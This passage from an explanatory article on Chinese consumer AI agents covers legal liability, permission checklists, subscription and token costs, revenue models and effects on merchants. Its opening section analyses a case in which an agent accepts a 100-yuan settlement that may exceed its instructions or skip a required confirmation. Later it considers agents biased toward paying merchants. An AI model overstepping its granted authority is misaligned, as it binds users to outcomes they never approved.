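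The passenger could argue that "sort out the compensation" did not include giving up 200 yuan. Under Article 171 of the Civil Code, an act beyond a representative's authority doesn't bind the person represented unless that person later accepts it. But Article 172 makes an exception when the other side had good reason to believe the representative had authority. Customer service saw messages from the passenger's own account and couldn't see the instructions behind them, so the exception would probably help the airline.

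The wording of the instruction may matter more in a dispute with the company that supplies the agent.

| Instruction | Position against the airline | Position against the agent's supplier |
|---|---|---|
| "Take whatever they offer" | The settlement very probably stands | Little to complain about |
| "Sort out the compensation" | The settlement probably stands | Arguable, because the limit is unclear |
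| "At least 200 yuan, in cash" | Still difficult if the airline didn't know | Stronger, because the agent broke a clear limit |
| "Show me every offer first" | Still difficult if the airline didn't know | Stronger, because the agent skipped a required confirmation |

The passenger could also ask a court to cancel the settlement for a serious misunderstanding, normally within 90 days of learning of it. The law is unsettled on whether a model's misreading counts as the passenger's misunderstanding. Acting promptly would help in any case, since keeping the 100 yuan without protest could look like acceptance.

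The supplier will point to its terms. Qwen's *使用政策* (2025), which took effect ten months before Qwen Go appeared, makes users responsible for judgements and actions they base on Qwen's output. This rule fits the case badly because the passenger neither saw the offer nor acted on it, unlike a person who reads a chatbot's advice and follows it. Newer terms may deal with agents directly, though Chinese law can void standard terms that unreasonably exclude a company's liability.

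If a court treated the service as a contract to handle someone's affairs, Article 929 of the Civil Code would make a paid supplier liable for losses caused by its fault. An unpaid supplier would be liable only for losses it caused intentionally or through gross negligence, but both must pay for losses caused by exceeding their authority. A court might instead see the agent as a tool the passenger chose to operate, which would make the claim much harder to win.

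The outcome may depend first on whether the passenger can produce the original instruction, the full chat and a record of what the agent asked before accepting. 王零壹 considers tracing responsibility the least developed part of China's emerging system for agents. With 200 yuan at stake, most people would complain to the airline and the supplier and go no further.

### A checklist for permissions

Before connecting an account:

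- Start with the one account that the errand needs, and leave out messages and health data unless they are essential.
- Look up how long the company keeps data and call recordings, whether it trains models on them, and how to delete them.
- Set a spending cap in the payment app, and keep the payment password to yourself.

Before an errand:

- State the highest price or lowest acceptable offer, and when the permission ends.
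- Ask to see the exact recipient, amount and terms before the agent pays, sends or agrees to anything.

Afterwards, and once a month:

- Check the order page or transcript as well as the agent's own report.
- Read the memory page, and cancel standing tasks that are no longer useful.
- Disconnect unused accounts, then log out unfamiliar devices from each account's own settings.

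## Who pays, and which company has the advantage

Xiaodou has a free plan and three paid ones, at 68, 200 and 500 yuan a month (about $10, $28 and $71). 凤凰网科技 took these prices from the App Store, which also lists yearly rates of 688, 2,048 and 5,088 yuan. By early December nobody had reported a separate fee for Qwen Go or Xiaowei.

ByteDance charges the same monthly prices for Doubao Pro, a subscription for demanding work that it launched on 24 June 2026. According to 新京报's *豆包正式推出“收费版”，标准套餐连续包月68元* (2026), the cheapest Doubao Pro plan gives at least five times the free allowance. The 200-yuan plan gives four times as much as the cheapest plan, and the 500-yuan plan ten times. Xiaodou's published prices came without allowances, so a buyer can't tell how many errands 68 yuan covers.

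### How many errands repay the fee

Qwen Go got a user 70 yuan in compensation for a late flight. One such payment a month would cover Xiaodou's cheapest plan, which costs 68 yuan. This comparison only gives a sense of scale, because the products are different and no tester has reported Xiaodou winning a claim.

| Monthly fee | Successful 70-yuan claims needed | Attempts needed if half succeed |
|---|---|---|
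| 68 yuan | 1 | 2 |
| 200 yuan | 3 | 6 |
| 500 yuan | 8 | 16 |

Few people have a late flight every month. With refunds of 52 yuan, like the one for the frying pan, a user would need four every three months to cover the cheapest plan. Mistakes increase the number of claims needed. If 80% of attempts bring in 70 yuan and the other 20% each cost the user 50 yuan, the average attempt is worth 46 yuan. Someone with one or two claims a year would do better on the free plan, if its allowance is large enough.

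Handing most errands to an agent saves time rather than money. To break even, a person who values an hour at 50 yuan would need to save about 82 minutes a month, after subtracting the time spent checking the agent's work.

Many people may not want to pay this much. Chinese users will accept paying an average of 48.3 yuan a month for AI, according to 虎嗅. A columnist in The Straits Times writes that Doubao's downloads "plunged" in May after ByteDance introduced paid tiers, but ByteDance didn't start selling them until late June. People in May were probably reacting to the notice about paid plans on Doubao's App Store page. Doubao's monthly users still rose over the summer, which suggests the prices did little harm to the free version.

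### Four sources of income

A company can charge the user, take a commission from the merchant, sell advertising or sell computing power. Each source of revenue gives the company a reason to favour some outcomes over others.

| Source of income | Who pays | How it can work against the user |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | The user | Every extra attempt costs the company money, so it saves if the agent gives up early |
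| Commission | The merchant, for each order | The company earns from a purchase but not from a refund, or from advice to buy nothing |
| Advertising | The merchant, for a place among the options | A hotel that paid can push a better one off the list |
| Sale of computing | The user or another business, by the amount used | A roundabout errand earns more than a short one |

Subscriptions create the mildest conflict, because a dissatisfied customer can cancel. If the plan has a usage allowance, though, and failed attempts use up as much of it as successful ones, an unreliable agent pushes users towards a more expensive plan. 虎嗅 also criticizes Doubao Pro for making it hard to see how it measures usage.

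Commissions could bias an assistant's recommendations without the user noticing. Suppose two shops sell the same refrigerator, one for 4,400 yuan and the other for 4,480. If only the more expensive shop pays a 3% commission, the assistant's owner earns about 134 yuan by recommending it, and the user pays 80 yuan more. No one has shown that any of the three companies does this.

Morgan Stanley expects Meta to eventually charge commissions on purchases made through Muse, according to 金融界's *AI智能体争夺30万亿美元消费市场* (2026). In one scenario for 2028, Muse has 100 million users who each make five requests a day. One request in ten is commercial and earns Meta 7 cents, which adds up to about $1.3 billion a year, or $13 (about 90 yuan) per user. Xiaodou's cheapest yearly plan brings in nearly eight times as much per subscriber, but a company can earn commissions from people who would never subscribe.

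Advertising may meet less resistance than subscriptions. In a Morgan Stanley survey, 64% of Chinese respondents accepted or tolerated advertisements in free AI services, and only about 17% said they would refuse to use an app that showed them. But users can see and ignore an advertisement on a page. If an agent picks one restaurant and books it, the user may never learn that another was left out because it hadn't paid.

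Selling computing is already a large business for Alibaba. Its AI cloud and computing services brought in about 48.4 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, up 45% from a year earlier, 北京商报 reported. Consumers are starting to buy computing too. On 2 November a shopping livestream sold nearly 100,000 one-month Qwen Office memberships in half an hour, at 0.01 yuan each instead of the usual 28 yuan. 北京商报 estimates that the memberships included about 2 trillion tokens in total, or roughly 20 million per buyer. Tokens are the small pieces of text that suppliers count to measure a model's work.

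### Why an errand costs more than an answer

A chatbot usually calls its model once per reply, but an agent calls it at every step of a task. Each call includes everything that happened before, unless the software shortens that history. If each step adds k tokens, a task of n steps sends the model k × n(n + 1)/2 tokens in total. At 2,000 tokens a step, a 20-step task sends 420,000 tokens, 210 times as many as a single 2,000-token question.

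This needn't be expensive. In October the Chinese AI company iFlytek offered a model at 0.9 yuan per million tokens of input and 3.6 yuan per million of output, according to a column on DoNews. At those prices, the errand would cost about 0.39 yuan if each step produced 200 tokens of output. iFlytek charges only 0.08 yuan per million for input its servers have kept from an earlier call. If all the repeated material qualified for that price, the cost would fall to about 0.08 yuan. The cloud computer, any phone calls and repeated attempts would cost extra.

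At the higher cost, a subscriber's 68 yuan fee would cover about 170 such errands. Free users are the difficulty, because if 100 million of them each ran one errand a day, running the model alone would cost between 8 million and 39 million yuan daily. A one-yuan commission on each ride or takeaway would cover that, which helps explain the interest in charging merchants.

The research firm Gartner estimates that an agent uses 5 to 30 times as many tokens as a chatbot for an equivalent task. CBINEWS's *AI推理越来越便宜，你的Agent却越来越贵* (2026) also reports that, in Gartner's more extreme comparison, an advanced reasoning agent costs 150 times as much per task as the most basic chatbot. Gartner expects the price of a token to fall 95% by 2030, which would offset at most a twentyfold rise in token use.

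Some of the extra tokens do little for the user. The Tencent Research Institute, in 虎嗅网's *Token不经济* (2026), describes ChatDev, a system in which several AI agents write software together. Nearly 40% of the tokens in its code-review stage passed along information the agents already had. A personal agent that hands parts of an errand to other agents could waste tokens in the same way.

ByteDance was already losing money on Doubao before it opened Xiaodou. 龙's *豆包正式推出收费版，三档定价、最高一年6000元，贵不贵？* cites a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost that Doubao used tens of millions of yuan of computing a day and earned less than 1 million. A brokerage estimated the computing at 132 million to 240 million yuan a day, but it based this on the price of the cheapest Doubao model, which may be well above what ByteDance spends to run it. Both estimates are for a service that most people use only to chat.

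### A forecast of 300 billion yuan

Morgan Stanley forecasts that consumer AI in China will bring in 294 billion yuan (about $42 billion) in 2030 and about 1.6 trillion yuan in 2040. Wallstreetcn reported in September that merchants would pay about 99% of the 2030 total.

| Paid by merchants | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising through AI | About 10 billion yuan | 319 billion yuan |
| Commissions on orders credited to AI | About 281 billion yuan | 1.24 trillion yuan |

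That leaves only about 3 billion yuan for everything else in 2030, including subscriptions. If Morgan Stanley is right, the prices on Xiaodou's App Store page will matter much less to the business than arrangements users don't see.

Morgan Stanley points out that revenue from consumer AI would partly replace existing sales, and that companies would have to spend on incentives and share revenue with partners. Its survey of advertisers supports the first point. Among those using AI or planning to, 72% said their total advertising budget hadn't changed.

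The 2030 figure of 281 billion yuan would also require 5.6 trillion yuan of orders at a 5% commission, a rate assumed here only for scale. That is about 9,300 yuan a year for each of the 602 million people in China who were using generative AI at the end of 2025. More people will use AI by 2030, and the forecast includes shopping assistants inside existing apps such as Taobao, so the total isn't absurd, but it isn't a forecast for personal agents alone.

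Morgan Stanley also does business in this sector, and in the same research it recommends Alibaba, Tencent and the delivery company Meituan to investors. This commercial interest doesn't make the forecast wrong.

Morgan Stanley's figure of 294 billion yuan is hard to check against independent estimates because they measure different things. Zhitong Finance's *Counterpoint* (2025) reports that Counterpoint Research, a technology research firm, expects consumers worldwide to spend $699 billion on generative AI in 2030. That figure includes hardware and measures what consumers pay, while Morgan Stanley's is almost entirely what merchants pay. Beijing's city government expects the "token economy" to exceed 1 trillion yuan during the 2026–2030 planning period, but it counts the whole supply chain.

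### Three claims to an advantage

Each company's case rests on something it already owns.

| Company | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Many errands end in a purchase or a payment. Alibaba owns Taobao and Amap, and its affiliate owns Alipay. | Qwen Go can finish more errands without outside help, and Alibaba can earn from them. |
| ByteDance | An agent needs users and has to know them well. Doubao has the most users of any Chinese chatbot, and Douyin and Feishu hold data on what people watch and work on. | Xiaodou will find users easily and make better choices for them. |
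| Tencent | Errands often involve friends or small businesses. WeChat has people's contacts, millions of businesses' customers and a payment system. | Xiaowei can work where people already are. |

**Alibaba.** The frying-pan refund supports Alibaba's case because Qwen Go found the order, the rules and the claims page on one company's site. The flight claim is weaker support because its result depended on persuading customer service. In Morgan Stanley's survey, 75% of respondents called AI search and chat inside shopping apps useful, and 57% said these features would make them buy more often. But people's predictions about their own shopping are weak evidence, and shopping apps can offer these features without a personal agent.

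Qwen Go is convenient because Alibaba owns the shop, but that also gives Alibaba a reason not to have it compare prices at other shops, which could make it less useful for finding a good price.

ByteDance has a large chatbot audience, but those users may not start using agents. In a Morgan Stanley survey, 94% of respondents had used a stand-alone AI app in the past month and 44% had used an agent tool, so between 40% and 47% of the app users must also have used an agent tool. The survey doesn't show how many of them had an agent run an errand, and some may have used one only for work.

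Citi surveyed 1,800 people in China and found "impressive breadth but limited depth" in how they used AI. Users' loyalty to any one AI tool also looks weak, since 64% of Morgan Stanley's respondents used five or more at once. For example, a Doubao user who wants a refund from Taobao can easily open Qwen for that task.

ByteDance hasn't yet tried to turn most of Doubao's users into agent users. TechNode describes Xiaodou as a separate place to test agent features before they reach Doubao's wider audience. So far, the behavioural data has helped Xiaodou spot a relevant Douyin event, but has also led it to give too much advice about job interviews. Knowing what someone watches is much more useful for recommending a video than for settling a claim.

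ByteDance is also trying to own more of the services. Doubao added shopping and group-buying, then began testing ride-hailing in June, according to TechNode's *Bytedance’s Doubao expands into ride-hailing with in-app taxi beta test* (2026). Owning more of them would reduce ByteDance's dependence on rivals that can block its assistant.

**Tencent.** Xiaowei's coffee and pizza orders are good evidence for Tencent's claim about mini programs. The services were available, the delivery address was stored and the user was already logged in. The claim about contacts is largely untested, because the feature that lets two people's assistants arrange a dinner was still in internal testing in September.

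The Straits Times columnist argues that agents need trust, identity, payments and real services, and that WeChat already has much of this. The columnist also doubts whether Tencent has enough computing power. If all of WeChat's 1.154 billion monthly users used an agent for one 20-step errand a week, running the model would cost about 13 million to 64 million yuan a day at iFlytek's prices. Tencent could probably afford that, but it would also need enough chips to handle peak demand, such as lunch orders at noon.

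A commentary on 凤凰网科技 argues that Alibaba uses AI to sell cloud services and Tencent uses it to defend WeChat, while Doubao has to make money itself. This probably overstates the pressure on ByteDance. 虎嗅 reports that the share of Doubao users who pay is not a core target for ByteDance in 2026, and ByteDance also sells computing to businesses. All three companies have other income, so they can wait for their assistants to make money, though not indefinitely. By August they were turning to office AI after spending billions of yuan to attract consumers, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI*.

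Alibaba and Tencent seem to have the advantage in errands that end in a purchase, because they control more of the steps between the request and the payment. ByteDance seems stronger in errands that depend on a person's videos or documents, such as the table of saved Douyin clips, but merchants are less likely to pay a commission on these.

### What agents cost merchants

An agent that compares prices helps customers but can hurt sellers. Morgan Stanley considers ride-hailing especially exposed, because a passenger going to the airport cares mainly about the price and the wait. An agent can check several companies and book the cheapest car. Restaurants and hotels are less exposed, because people like to look at pictures and choose for themselves.

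Merchants may also have to pay for customers who used to come free. More than 80% of retailers' online traffic is now free or direct, according to Morgan Stanley's research on American internet companies. If a regular customer starts ordering through an agent that takes 5%, the shop loses 5 yuan on a 100-yuan order it would have received anyway. In Morgan Stanley's survey of Chinese advertisers, 47% expected all sides to share the gains from AI, and 37% expected the platforms to gain most.

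If an agent phones ten restaurants and books one, the other nine have answered its questions for nothing, as 凤凰网科技's reviewer points out. Restaurants also can't tell whether the agent is calling for a real customer or for marketing or fraud, so it is understandable that some hung up on Xiaodou.

Restaurants' time on the phone grows quickly if everyone does this. If 100 diners choose among the same ten restaurants and each diner's agent calls all ten, every restaurant gets 100 calls. At 54 seconds a call, the length of Xiaodou's one successful enquiry, each restaurant spends 90 minutes on the phone for an average of ten bookings. If each agent called only one restaurant, the average time would be nine minutes.

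The reviewer suggests connecting agents directly to merchants' booking and stock systems. Software can answer a hundred enquiries about available tables at almost no cost, and the customer gets an answer in seconds. But the restaurant has to keep the system up to date, including when guests walk in, or an agent will book a table that is already taken. Small restaurants that don't take bookings would gain little.

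A direct system suits both sides if it charges the restaurant less than the cost of the calls it replaces. For a restaurant worker paid 30 yuan an hour, a 54-second call costs the employer 0.45 yuan, so answering ten calls for each booking costs 4.50 yuan. A 5% commission on a 200-yuan dinner would be 10 yuan. On wages alone, the phone would be cheaper for the restaurant, though calls at the busiest time of the evening also take staff away from guests.

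Agents could also make fewer calls without any new system. An agent could call restaurants in the customer's order of preference and stop at the first one with an available table. If each restaurant has a 50% chance of having one, the agent will make about two calls on average instead of ten. The customer can't compare all ten restaurants, but that is a small loss for an ordinary dinner.
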